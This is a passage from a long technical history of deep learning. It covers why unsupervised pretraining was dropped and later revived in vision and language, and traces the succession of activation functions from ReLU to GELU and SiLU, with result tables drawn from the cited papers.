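In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) ran the comparison that the earlier papers lacked. They trained networks with and without pretraining and with different activation functions, keeping the rest of the procedure nearly the same. Most of the networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 units, and pretraining used denoising autoencoders. The datasets included NISTP, a set of distorted handwritten characters, and NORB, a set of pictures of toys on cluttered backgrounds.

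| Test error | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | NISTP | NORB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled training images | 50,000 | 50,000 | 81.9 million | 233,172 |
| Tanh, random weights | 1.57% | 52.62% | 36.46% | 19.29% |
| Tanh, pretrained | 1.16% | 50.79% | 35.89% | 17.66% |
| ReLU, random weights | 1.43% | 50.86% | 32.64% | 16.40% |
| ReLU, pretrained | 1.20% | 49.96% | 32.86% | 16.46% |

Glorot and colleagues concluded that pretraining brought "almost no improvement" to ReLU networks. That is fair for the two large data sets, but it understates the benefit on MNIST, where pretraining led to 23 fewer misclassified test images. That is close to the 26-image lead that Hinton and colleagues had over the best conventional neural network in 2006.

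They also varied the share of NORB's labels that the networks could use. Pretraining helped ReLU networks a lot when labels were few, less as labels were added, and not at all when the networks used every label. Tanh networks benefited however many labels they had. Erhan and colleagues' networks used sigmoid units rather than ReLUs, which probably explains why pretraining kept its advantage throughout training on 10 million labelled digits. More labels seem to make pretraining redundant only in a network that can learn well from them.

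Pretraining still clearly helped on a text task. Glorot and colleagues had 10,000 restaurant reviews with star ratings and 300,000 without. A pretrained ReLU network with three hidden layers predicted the ratings with a typical error of 0.746 stars, while the same network without pretraining got no lower than 0.833.

### Images and speech in 2012

Many people date the modern era of deep learning to AlexNet, the network Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton used to win the 2012 ImageNet image recognition competition. It used ReLUs and convolutional layers, and was trained on two GPUs with about 1.2 million labelled photographs. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It started from random weights, although its designers expected pretraining to help. They did not test a pretrained version, so AlexNet showed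 that a network could win without pretraining but not whether pretraining would have improved its results.

Speech researchers took longer to abandon pretraining because it had worked so well for them. Their recognisers used neural networks to identify the sounds in short stretches of audio. According to Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook, pretraining these networks cut the error rate on TIMIT, a standard test of recognising individual speech sounds, from about 26% to 20.7%. Companies, including Google, soon adopted pretrained networks. These companies had far more transcribed speech than academic researchers did. According to the textbook, once they combined this data with better initialisation and training methods, they found that pretraining was unnecessary or made no significant difference.

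Two papers from 2013 cite the same speech experiments by Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton, one as evidence that deep networks train without difficulty from random weights and the other as evidence that pretraining still improves performance on new data. Both claims can be true, since a network can train well from random weights and still do slightly better with pretraining.

### Momentum, and the end of Hessian-free optimisation

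The first of those papers, *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning* (Sutskever, Martens, Dahl and Hinton, 2013), showed that a much simpler method could do nearly everything that Hessian-free optimisation did.

Momentum, which dates from 1964, gives the weights a velocity v:

new v = μv − ε × (slope of the loss)

new weights = old weights + new v

Here ε is the learning rate and μ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old velocity remains. If the slope stays the same, the velocity grows to 1/(1 − μ) times an ordinary step, or 100 times when μ is 0.99. If the slope keeps changing sign, the steps largely cancel. Momentum therefore speeds up movement along a valley without adding much to the bouncing across it. Nesterov's variant measures the slope at the point where the current velocity would take the weights, which corrects overshooting sooner.

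On the autoencoder for curves, stochastic gradient descent reached a training error of 0.48 without momentum and 0.074 with Nesterov's variant of momentum. Martens had reported 0.11 with Hessian-free optimisation in 2010, and an improved version of that method reached 0.058. The pattern was similar for faces, where the error was 36.4 without momentum, 7.7 with Nesterov's variant, 12.0 in Martens's 2010 results and 7.5 with the improved Hessian-free method. Martens's 2010 figures included a penalty on large weights, so they are not exactly comparable with the others.

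Training with momentum required suitable starting weights. For networks of ordinary sigmoid units, Sutskever and colleagues used a scheme from Martens's 2010 paper that gives each unit just 15 nonzero incoming weights. Doubling the size of these weights raised the final error on the curves task only from 0.074 to 0.083, but halving it raised the error to 16.

Researchers had studied momentum extensively in the 1990s but had not found that it mattered much. In theory, noise in the gradient would cancel its advantage near the end of training, and some experts advised against using it. Sutskever and colleagues argued that these researchers had focused on the wrong phase, because most of a deep network's training happens well before the end.

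Hessian-free optimisation was therefore the method to beat for only about three years. In 2015, Arjovsky's *Saddle-free Hessian-free Optimization* described second-order methods, which use curvature, as of limited use in deep learning. It attributed this to the computation they require and their tendency to head for saddle points, where the slope is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Nobody had refuted Martens's results, and the improved version still had the lowest errors on all three autoencoders. Hessian-free optimisation had helped to displace pretraining, but researchers had little reason to use it once a method that took two lines of arithmetic came so close.

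The two methods were also more alike than they seemed. Martens had found that starting each search from the previous step made his method about ten times better. Sutskever and colleagues pointed out that this is a form of momentum, because if each search stopped after a single step, Hessian-free optimisation would become Nesterov's method with a different rule for the learning rate.

### Which change did the work?

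| Work | Activation | Starting weights | Optimiser | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cireşan and colleagues | Tanh | Uniform, well scaled | Gradient descent | Labelled digits, warped |
| Glorot and Bengio | Tanh | Variance 2/(n_in + n_out) | Gradient descent | Labelled images |
| Martens | Sigmoid | 15 per unit | Hessian-free | Reconstruction, no labels |
| Glorot and colleagues | ReLU | Random | Gradient descent | Labelled images and text |
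| AlexNet | ReLU | Random | Momentum | 1.2 million labelled photographs |
| Sutskever and colleagues | Sigmoid | 15 per unit | Momentum | Reconstruction, no labels |

Neither the new activation function nor labelled data can have been essential for training deep networks, because four of the six trained them without that function and the autoencoders used no labels. Better starting weights are the best-supported explanation. Sutskever and colleagues blamed earlier failures, including those in Hinton and Salakhutdinov's 2006 paper, mainly on badly designed random weights, and halving the weights was enough to bring the failure back. Erhan and colleagues' test of weight size doesn't count against this, because it covered only shallow networks.

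Good starting weights made deep networks trainable, but training them well still took a lot of computation. Sutskever and colleagues made 750,000 updates per run, and Cireşan and colleagues trained their best network for almost five days on a GPU.

None of this explains why pretraining gave lower test errors when labels were scarce. That advantage disappeared only with more labelled data and, on NORB, ReLUs as well. Better initial weights and optimisers made pretraining unnecessary for fitting the training data, but it took labels and ReLUs together to make it unnecessary for doing well on new data, so a field with few labels would have had good reason to keep it.

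### Evidence that pretraining still helped

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli went against the trend in the second 2013 paper, *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They accepted that pretraining was no longer necessary, but asked whether it still helped alongside the new methods. In an appendix, they reviewed the published comparisons and reported that networks learned faster from pretrained weights than from carefully scaled random ones, with both gradient descent and Hessian-free optimisation. Given enough time, networks with random starting weights could reach the same training error, but pretraining still tended to give better results on new data.

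Saxe and colleagues also offered an explanation, based on networks without activation functions, whose training is simple enough to analyse exactly. They trained such networks on MNIST with up to 100 layers. Learning took longer as depth increased when the networks started from random weights scaled as Glorot and Bengio proposed, but not when they started from pretrained weights. Scaled random weights preserve the size of a signal only on average. Over many layers, they greatly amplify a few of its components and almost erase the rest, including most of the error signal. Pretraining avoids this when the main patterns of variation in the inputs are also the ones that matter for the task, which is approximately true of MNIST.

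But this analysis also undermined the case for pretraining, because Saxe and colleagues found random starting weights that worked equally well. They made each layer's initial weights a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a signal without stretching it. At every depth, learning times were indistinguishable from those with pretraining, and the method needed no unlabelled data.

Saxe and colleagues predicted that pretraining's modest advantage over scaled random weights would grow in deeper networks, even those with activation functions. Much deeper networks arrived in 2015, but their designers dealt with depth by adding connections that skip layers, so the prediction was barely tested. According to the appendix, nobody by 2013 had tried combining pretraining with well-tuned momentum, or with convolutional networks, newer regularisation and large labelled data sets. Researchers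 were adopting those methods and giving up pretraining before they knew what it would add.

### Did pretraining cause the revival?

Hinton compared stacked RBMs to an enzyme, implying that they sped up a change that was possible without them. Later results support this. Backpropagation and momentum were decades old by 2006, and one line of algebra is enough to work out suitable starting weights. Convolutional networks had been learning without pretraining all along. Pretraining looked indispensable partly because researchers compared pretrained networks with ones that started from badly chosen weights.

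Pretraining may even have delayed the simpler solution. Cireşan and colleagues suggested that nobody had published results for very large plain networks partly because deep networks had not seemed to work better than shallow ones, and they cited the 2007 pretraining paper by Bengio and colleagues to support this. But pretraining also drew researchers to the problem of training deep networks. Sutskever and colleagues credit it with the renewed attention to deep networks, and both they and Martens tested their methods on the 2006 autoencoders. Glorot and Bengio set out to understand why ordinary training did so much worse than pretraining, a question that would probably not have come up without it.

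Pretraining probably brought the revival forward by a few years, mostly by persuading researchers that deep networks were worth training. They needed persuading because the experiments took so long. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that processors had been at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried plain networks on MNIST in the 1990s. At that speed, the team's own best run would have taken about ten years.

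## Why did computer vision drop unsupervised pretraining and later take it up again?

Unsupervised pretraining had its most famous success in vision in 2012, the year AlexNet won the ImageNet competition without it. That June, news reports described a Google network that had learned to recognise cats without labels. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes how the network was trained on 10 million frames, each from a different YouTube video. It had nine layers and a billion weights, over ten times as many weights as other large networks of the time. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores.

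The network was an autoencoder built from three copies of the same stage. Each stage had to rebuild its input x while keeping most of its features inactive, which meant minimising

‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + 0.1 × Σ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²)

W₁ and W₂ are the encoding and decoding weights, Hⱼ defines a group of neighbouring features, and ε is a small constant. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second grows with the number of feature groups in use. Le and colleagues added up the losses of the three stages and trained all the layers together, so they had already given up greedy layer-wise training.

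They then searched the network for units that responded to particular objects. The best unit for cats distinguished them from other images with 74.8% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no cat". Le and colleagues picked this unit using the test images, which inflates its score, but the same search in an untrained network found nothing better than 66.0%. The best unit for faces scored 81.7%. That fell to 72.5% when they removed images containing faces from the training set, so the unit had learned from the unlabelled faces.

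Finally, they fine-tuned the network on ImageNet's labels and compared it with an identical network that started from random weights.

| Accuracy on ImageNet | About 10,000 categories | About 22,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Previous best | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| Random starting weights | 16.1% | 13.6% |
| Unsupervised pretraining | 19.2% | 15.8% |

The 15.8% result got the most attention, but about two-thirds of its improvement over the previous best came from training a very large network on labels, without pretraining. Pretraining mattered more on the version of the dataset with fewer categories, where the network would have fallen just short of the record without it.

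### Labelled photographs took over

AlexNet was trained on about 1,200 labelled photographs for each of its 1,000 categories, while Le and colleagues had roughly 320 per category in the larger version of their task. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers soon found that features learned from ImageNet's labels also worked well on many other tasks. Designers of object detectors, starting with R-CNN and OverFeat, took a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned it to locate objects.

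Vision researchers kept pretraining networks but did it with labels. This weakened the case for unsupervised pretraining, whose best remaining use was on tasks with few labels. For those tasks, anyone could download a network trained on ImageNet, whose labels had already been paid for.

### When unlabelled images still helped

Nobody had yet tested whether unsupervised pretraining improved a modern convolutional network. Paine, Khorrami and colleagues (2014) tested this in *An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances*, using ReLUs and newer forms of regularisation. They pretrained convolutional autoencoders on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images without labels, still one layer at a time. They then fine-tuned the networks on 100 to 5,000 labelled images per class.

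With 100 labels per class, there were 50 unlabelled images for every labelled one, and pretraining added 4.09 percentage points to an accuracy of 44.3%. Data augmentation, which here meant shifted and mirrored copies of the images, added 2.67 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, added 0.59 points. All three together added 15.86 points, about twice the sum of their separate effects. When every image had a label, and the ratio was therefore one to one, pretraining lowered accuracy by 0.67 points.

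Paine and colleagues also reran an earlier experiment, which used slightly shifted images:

| Labelled images per class | Unlabelled images per labelled image | Accuracy from random weights | Accuracy with pretraining | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 47.01% | 55.45% | 8.44 |
| 500 | 10 | 64.76% | 68.42% | 3.66 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 73.30% | 74.06% | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 82.73% | 83.64% | 0.91 |

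In both comparisons, the benefit of pretraining mostly disappears as the number of labels grows, but the results differ on whether pretraining then hurts performance. The loss of 0.67 points is probably too small to settle this.

Paine and colleagues used 100,000 unlabelled images and 1,000 labelled ones from STL-10, a set of photographs designed for testing unsupervised methods. Pretraining raised accuracy by 3.87 points, from 62.01% to 65.88%. Randomly shifting the colours of the labelled images raised it by 6.5 points, and pretraining then added only 1.69 points more.

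The ratio of unlabelled to labelled images is a good first guide to where unsupervised pretraining would survive or return. It fits earlier results from other fields. Pretraining clearly helped with restaurant reviews, where there were 30 unlabelled examples for each labelled one, and speech companies dropped it once they had plenty of transcripts. The ratio also fits more recent advice from Meta's *Introducing DINOv3*, which recommends self-supervised learning where annotations are scarce or costly, such as for measuring the height of forests from satellite images.

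But Paine and colleagues never varied the ratio of unlabelled to labelled images by itself. On CIFAR-10 they kept the unlabelled images fixed and changed the number of labels, so the effect could come entirely from having few labels. The STL-10 test is a rough check, because it had the same 100 labels per class as the smallest CIFAR-10 test but twice the ratio, and the gain was about the same. The Google network had only a few unlabelled images per labelled one, yet pretraining still helped, probably because each category had so few labels.

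### Labelled pretraining was often unnecessary too

Pretraining on ImageNet's labels was standard for object detection when *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) tested whether detectors needed it. The test used COCO, which has 118,000 training photographs with objects marked by people. The paper measured detectors by average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects, placing boxes accurately and avoiding false alarms.

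With a typical amount of training, pretraining looked essential. The pretrained detector scored 40.3, while the one with random starting weights scored 36.8. After three times as much training, the pretrained detector scored 41.1 and the other scored 41.3. Kaiming He and colleagues argued that the longer schedule made the comparison fairer, because the pretrained network had already been trained about 100 times on each of more than a million ImageNet photographs.

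Their other condition was suitable normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. The usual method, batch normalisation, relies on averages over a batch of images, but detectors work on such large images that only about two fit on each GPU, too few for reliable averages. Pretrained detectors could reuse averages from ImageNet, but detectors with random weights had none to reuse, so He and colleagues gave all their networks normalisation that either didn't depend on the batch or shared averages across GPUs. As with the badly scaled starting weights of 2006, an unrelated training problem had made pretraining look more necessary than it was.

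They then reduced the number of labelled photographs:

| COCO training images | Average precision, pretrained | Average precision, random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

Tuning the training settings for random weights raised the last figure only to 5.4. The randomly initialised network fitted its 1,000 training images as well as the pretrained one but did much worse on new images. When labels are that scarce, pretraining acts as a regulariser, as Erhan and colleagues had found with unsupervised pretraining.

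Pretraining also helped on another collection, PASCAL VOC, where the pretrained detector scored 82.7 and the one without pretraining scored 77.6. This result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule based on the ratio of ImageNet photographs to training images. The ratio was about 85 to 1 for VOC's 15,000 images, where pretraining helped, and about 130 to 1 for the 10,000-image COCO set, where it made no difference. The results do fit a rule based on the number of labelled objects, since pretraining helped only on the two sets with the fewest. A COCO photograph has about seven objects and a VOC photograph 2.3, so the 10,000-image COCO set has roughly 70,000, VOC 35,000 and the 3,500-image COCO set 25,000.

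Kaiming He and colleagues called ImageNet pretraining "a historical workaround" for a shortage of data or computing power, and suggested that collecting labels for the task itself could be more worthwhile. Their experiment showed that pretraining often doesn't improve final accuracy, but vision researchers kept using it, partly to save time. As He and colleagues had pointed out, pretrained networks are free to download, and fine-tuning one is much faster than training from scratch.

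### New ways to learn from images alone

Meanwhile, other researchers had been looking for better ways to learn from unlabelled images. They trained networks to put shuffled pieces of a picture back in order, add colour to black-and-white photographs or work out how far an image had been rotated. Researchers call these pretext tasks because nobody needs the answers and the aim is to make the network learn useful features.

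Contrastive learning was more successful. A program makes two altered versions of each image, for instance by cropping it differently and shifting its colours. The network learns to give the two versions similar outputs and to give different images dissimilar ones. The loss for one image is

loss = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the two versions, each s⁻ is the similarity to a different image, and τ sets how strongly the loss depends on differences between these similarities. If τ is 0.5, s⁺ is 0.9 and there are three s⁻ values of 0.1, the loss is 0.47. If the three s⁻ values rise to 0.5, the loss rises to 0.85. SimCLR (2020) takes the other images from the same batch, so it needs very large batches. MoCo, from the same period, keeps a queue of outputs from earlier batches. It computes these outputs with a slowly changing copy of the network,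 so that old and new ones stay comparable.

The idea had a precedent in the results Paine and colleagues reported. The best method in their STL-10 comparison trained a network to recognise altered versions of the same image, and it scored 72.8% against 70.2% for their own method. Siméoni and colleagues count work of this kind among the forerunners of contrastive learning. So by 2014 there was some evidence, from a single benchmark, that training networks to tell images apart might work better than training them to reconstruct images.

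DINO (2021) uses self-distillation, which doesn't compare different images at all. It has two networks with the same architecture, a student and a teacher. They see different crops of the same image, and each assigns it probabilities over a large set of categories that have no predefined meaning. The student learns to match the teacher by minimising −Σ p_teacher log p_student. Gradient descent never changes the teacher. Its weights follow the student's:

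new teacher weights = λ × old teacher weights + (1 − λ) × student weights

With λ at 0.994, the teacher moves 0.6% of the way towards the student at each step.

The two networks could agree perfectly without learning anything by giving the same answer for every image. DINO prevents this by subtracting a running average from the teacher's outputs, so that no category dominates, and by sharpening the resulting probabilities, so that they can't all become equal. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes self-distillation as the currently dominant approach to self-supervised learning in vision.

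Masked autoencoders (MAE) are much closer to the methods of the 2000s. The method divides an image into square patches and hides most of them, typically three quarters, and the network learns to reconstruct the missing pixels. Siméoni and colleagues point out that this is a form of denoising autoencoder, an idea from 2008. It became practical at scale with the vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches and can skip the hidden ones. Kaiming He, who had questioned ImageNet pretraining in 2018, led the work on both MoCo and MAE.

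### Vision models in 2025 and 2026

For several years these methods did well on standard tests but were hard to scale up. According to Siméoni and colleagues, Meta's DINOv2 was the first self-supervised model to match or beat open versions of the best caption-trained models on a range of tasks. Its successor, DINOv3, has 6.7 billion weights and was trained mainly on a set of 1.689 billion images, about 1,300 times as many as the standard ImageNet set of labelled photographs. DINOv3 set records in object detection and segmentation (labelling every pixel) with the pretrained network frozen and only task-specific parts trained on top.

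Results depended on which unlabelled images were used as well as how many. Siméoni and colleagues selected a varied and useful subset from 17 billion images in public Instagram posts. In a shorter training run, training on the selected images gave 87.2% on ImageNet classification, against 84.8% for unselected ones. On a test of finding matching pictures of Paris landmarks, the selected images gave a score of 85.9, against 63.3 for unselected ones. They chose some of the images for their similarity to those in existing research data sets, so human choices still shaped the training even though it used no labels.

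Scale also caused a new problem. Classification kept improving as training went on, but segmentation got worse after about 200,000 updates, because the features of unrelated patches became too similar. Siméoni and colleagues fixed this with Gram anchoring, which adds the loss

‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

X_S contains the student's patch features, and X_G contains those from an earlier point in training. Each product is a table of the similarities between all pairs of patches, so the features can keep changing as long as these similarities stay close to the earlier ones. A shorter training run or a smaller model would have shown much less of the problem.

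In July 2026, Fu and colleagues compared leading models by freezing each network and training a single linear layer on top. The table below shows some of their results. Depth error is in metres on indoor scenes (lower is better), and the segmentation score measures overlap with the correct regions.

| Model | Pretraining | Weights | Depth error | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-Vision | Self-distillation, plus predicting boundaries | 1.1 billion | 0.296 | 53.5 |
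| V-JEPA 2.1 | Predicting features of hidden regions in video | 2 billion | 0.307 | 47.9 |
| DINOv3 | Self-distillation | 7 billion | 0.309 | 55.9 |
| DINOv2 | Self-distillation | 1 billion | 0.372 | 49.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | Matching images with captions | 1 billion | 0.494 | 42.7 |

Fu and colleagues trained their own model, LingBot-Vision, by hiding the patches that contain the edges of objects. The network cannot fill in these patches by copying their neighbours.

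Supervised pretraining now looks weak on tasks like these. In an outdoor segmentation contest, a supervised network with 3 billion weights scored 66.05%, while a DINOv3 network with 840 million scored 74.68%, according to the *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026). The gap was smaller when *Data-Efficient Surgical Phase Segmentation in Small-Incision Cataract Surgery* (2026) compared methods for identifying the stages of an eye operation. DINOv3 beat a standard supervised image network on average, but its smallest version was only about level with a supervised video network.

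Self-supervised learning has not taken over vision, though. CLIP (2021) uses the contrastive loss but pairs each image with its caption from the web instead of with another version of itself. Captions are a kind of label that is easy to collect, and SigLIP 2, a descendant of CLIP, learned from more than 40 billion image–caption pairs. *When Does Sharing Work?* (November 2026) calls training on such pairs the dominant way to learn general-purpose visual features. It is especially useful for models that combine vision and language. Google's Gemma 3, for example, uses a frozen SigLIP network to process images, as *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes.

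Siméoni and colleagues claim only that DINOv3 is comparable to the descendants of CLIP at recognising what a whole image shows. Its clear advantage is in tasks that depend on where things are in the image, which captions rarely describe. Some developers combine the two approaches. In *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)*, Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) trained one network to imitate SigLIP 2, DINOv3 and the segmentation model SAM3.

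A forecaster using a rule based on the ratio of unlabelled to labelled images could therefore have predicted that unsupervised pretraining would return to vision, but not that it would face competition from captions or which method would work. Unlabelled photographs were plentiful throughout the 2010s, but vision researchers still needed most of the decade to find good ways of using them.

### Language never gave up the principle

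Researchers in language processing had a good training task from the start. A language model reads a passage and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its loss at each position is

loss = −log P(next token | all earlier tokens)

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39, and if it gives it a probability of 1, the loss is zero. Every position in every text provides a training example without anyone having to label it.

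Siméoni et al. and Fu et al. both attribute the difference between language and vision to the form of the data. Text consists of separate symbols from a fixed vocabulary, so a model can assign a probability to every possible answer. Images have no such units. A 16-by-16-pixel colour patch contains 768 numbers, and if each takes one of 256 values, there are more than 10^1800 possible patches. Neighbouring pixels are also so similar that a network can often fill in a missing patch without recognising anything in the picture.

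Language also had no labelled dataset as useful as ImageNet was for vision, so researchers had less reason to stop using unlabelled text. In the early 2010s, they mostly reused word vectors learned from that text, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of single words. From 2018, with models such as BERT, which learns by filling in masked words, they reused the entire network. Training for today's large language models still starts with predicting the next token in enormous amounts of text, which makes these models the most successful use so far of the principle behind the 2006 work.

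### Which parts of the 2006 method came back

Pretraining on unlabelled data is normal again in computer vision. Autoencoders have also returned, in masked form, but restricted Boltzmann machines and contrastive divergence have not. Contrastive learning is unrelated to contrastive divergence, despite the similar name.

Fine-tuning, which the 2006 network needed to beat ordinary methods, has become less important. DINOv3 leaves the pretrained network unchanged, so a single pass through it can serve several tasks at once.

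Greedy layer-wise training has not returned to standard practice either, but a loosely related method has shown promise. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) began with vision transformers of four layers and repeatedly inserted copies of existing layers until there were 24 or 32. This cut the computation for pretraining by 13.9% to 24.8%. For one masked autoencoder, ImageNet accuracy rose from 60.28% to 63.64% when they copied the last layers each time, but fell to 59.59% when they copied a block from the middle. Unlike in 2006, the lower layers were never frozen, and the networks could already train at full depth, so the purpose of adding layers in stages was just to reduce computation.

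## Why have activation functions been replaced so often?

Researchers have tried many activation functions because replacing one usually means changing a single line of code, whereas giving up stacked RBMs meant changing the whole training procedure. The survey *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) lists 400, of which perhaps half a dozen have ever been the default in widely used networks.

By 2012 ReLU was displacing the sigmoid and tanh. Most later proposals behave much like ReLU for positive inputs and differ in their outputs for negative ones. In the table, σ is the sigmoid and Φ(x) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard normal distribution is below x.

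| Function | Formula | Output at −1 | Output at −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 0 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU | x if x > 0, otherwise 0.01x | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Parametric ReLU | x if x > 0, otherwise ax, with a learned from a start of 0.25 | −0.25 at the start | −1.25 at the start |
| ELU | x if x > 0, otherwise e^x − 1 | −0.63 | −0.99 |
| SELU | 1.0507x if x > 0, otherwise 1.758(e^x − 1) | −1.11 | −1.75 |
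| GELU | x · Φ(x) | −0.16 | −0.000001 |
| SiLU, or Swish | x · σ(x) | −0.27 | −0.03 |
| Squared ReLU | max(0, x)² | 0 | 0 |

### Units that stop learning

Researchers call a ReLU unit dead when its input is negative for every training example, because no gradient then reaches its weights and it stops learning.

Maxout units don't have this problem, although Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2013), in *Maxout Networks*, designed them mainly to get more out of dropout. A maxout unit computes k weighted sums instead of one and outputs the largest:

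h = max(z₁, …, z_k)

A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums of its inputs. With two sums, one fixed at zero, it is a ReLU. If the sums are z and −z, it computes the absolute value of z. Because the network learns the weights in these sums, it also learns the shape of its activation function.

Maxout set records on four image benchmarks. It cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 14.98% to 11.68%, but only from 9.50% to 9.38% with shifted and mirrored training images. Better preprocessing and larger networks explain part of the first gain, since they also took ReLU networks past the old record. In a direct comparison, ReLU networks needed about k times as many parameters to come close to maxout, where k is the number of linear functions in each maxout unit. *Fast and Accurate Deep Network Learning by Exponential Linear Units (ELUs)* (Clevert, Unterthiner and Hochreiter, 2015) includes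 a table in which six other designs have lower errors than maxout on CIFAR-10.

Leaky ReLU, also from 2013, is a simpler repair that gives negative inputs a slope of 0.01. Clevert and colleagues (2015) cite the original leaky ReLU experiments as showing that it is better than ReLU, but *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) cites the same experiments as showing a "negligible impact on accuracy".

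Kaiming He's group used a parametric ReLU, in which the network learns the slope for negative inputs. In a 14-layer network, this cut the ImageNet error from 33.82% to 32.64%. A version with one slope per layer, which added only 13 parameters, reached 32.71%.

The same paper contained a less conspicuous idea that lasted better. Glorot and Bengio had derived their starting weights for functions that are nearly linear around zero. ReLU removes half of the signal's mean square at each layer, so He and colleagues doubled the variance of the weights to compensate:

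n · Var(w) = 2

Without the doubling, a typical signal shrinks by a factor of √2 per layer, or about 33,000 over 30 layers. A 30-layer network learned with the new weights but stalled with the old ones, while at 14 layers the choice made almost no difference.

### Shifted means

ReLU outputs are never negative, so their average is above zero. The next layer receives that average as an extra bias, which shifts whenever the weights below it change. Clevert and colleagues proved that the natural gradient, a corrected gradient that usually takes too much computation to use, would counteract this shift. They argued that negative outputs would partly counteract it with little computation. Their exponential linear unit (ELU) levels off at −1, so that noise in the input of an inactive unit has little effect.

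On CIFAR-100, ELU had an average error of 28.75% over ten runs, compared with 31.56% for ReLU. The simpler function max(−1, x) reached 29.35%, which suggests that most of the benefit came from allowing negative outputs rather than from the exponential curve. On ImageNet, an ELU network needed 160,000 updates to reach the same error that a ReLU network reached after 200,000. Each update took slightly longer, so training time fell by about 15%.

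Batch normalisation, also from 2015, centres the activations directly. It improved Clevert and colleagues' ReLU networks but not their ELU networks, as one would expect if batch normalisation and ELU fix the same problem. The ELU networks still performed better in their tests. In *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) compared the functions in other networks with batch normalisation. ELU had a higher error rate than ReLU, at 8.41% against 8.16% on CIFAR-10 and 22.98% against 21.77% on CIFAR-100.

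### A function derived from theory

The laboratory in Linz that had proposed ELU then tried to make normalisation unnecessary. In *Self-Normalizing Neural Networks*, Klambauer, Unterthiner and colleagues (2017) worked out how the mean and variance of the activations change from one layer to the next. They looked for a function that would keep the mean at 0 and the variance at 1. By solving the equations, they found that ELU does this when scaled by two constants, λ ≈ 1.0507 and α ≈ 1.6733. The result is the scaled exponential linear unit (SELU).

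They also proved that activations near these values move closer to them. Close to the target, each layer reduces an error in the variance to about 78% of its size, so a variance of 1.1 falls to about 1.01 after ten layers. The proof, done partly by computer in an appendix of about 90 pages, assumes wide layers, independent activations and weights that stay close to a normalised state.

The experiments used densely connected networks. On 121 mostly small classification tasks, SELU networks had the best average rank among seven kinds of neural network. On the 46 larger tasks, they also ranked first among 24 methods of all kinds, though not significantly ahead of support vector machines. Their advantage was clearest in deep networks. On a toxicity prediction test, SELU networks with 32 layers scored 82.5, and the best alternative at that depth scored 80.4. But when each method used its best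 depth, the scores were 84.5 and 84.3.

SELU did badly in the networks most researchers were using. In *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017), Ramachandran, Zoph and Le reported that it scored 23.5 on an English–German translation test, against 27.8 for ReLU. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) also found ELU and SELU worse than ReLU. SELU was still useful in some specialised networks, such as the speech recognition network in *SNDCNN* (2019), where it replaced batch normalisation.

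The theorem is still correct, but most designers had already solved the problem it addressed by putting normalisation into their networks. SELU was unnecessary in those networks even before its accuracy came into question.

### Smooth functions

Hendrycks and Gimpel reached the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU) by a looser argument. ReLU multiplies its input by 0 or 1 depending on the input's sign, and dropout multiplies by 0 at random. They combined the two by multiplying the input x by 1 with probability Φ(x) and by 0 otherwise. GELU is the average result, x · Φ(x). An input of −1 is kept 15.9% of the time, so the output is −0.159. Unlike ReLU, GELU has no corner at zero, and they suggested its curvature might help a network approximate complicated functions.

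The evidence for GELU over ReLU was modest. Replacing ReLU with GELU cut the median error over three or five runs from 8.16% to 7.89% on CIFAR-10, from 21.77% to 20.74% on CIFAR-100, and from 12.67% to 12.57% on labelling the parts of speech in tweets. Ranking the candidates in 2016 by their published gains on CIFAR-100 would have put ELU well ahead of GELU, although GELU later became far more common.

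Researchers arrived at the function x · σ(x) at least three times. Hendrycks and Gimpel mentioned it as a rough approximation to GELU that performed slightly worse. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017) designed it by hand in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, called it the SiLU, and tested it on Tetris and Atari games. Later that year, Ramachandran and colleagues at Google used an automated search to find x · σ(βx), where β is a constant or a learned number, and named it Swish. With β = 1, Swish is the same function as the SiLU.

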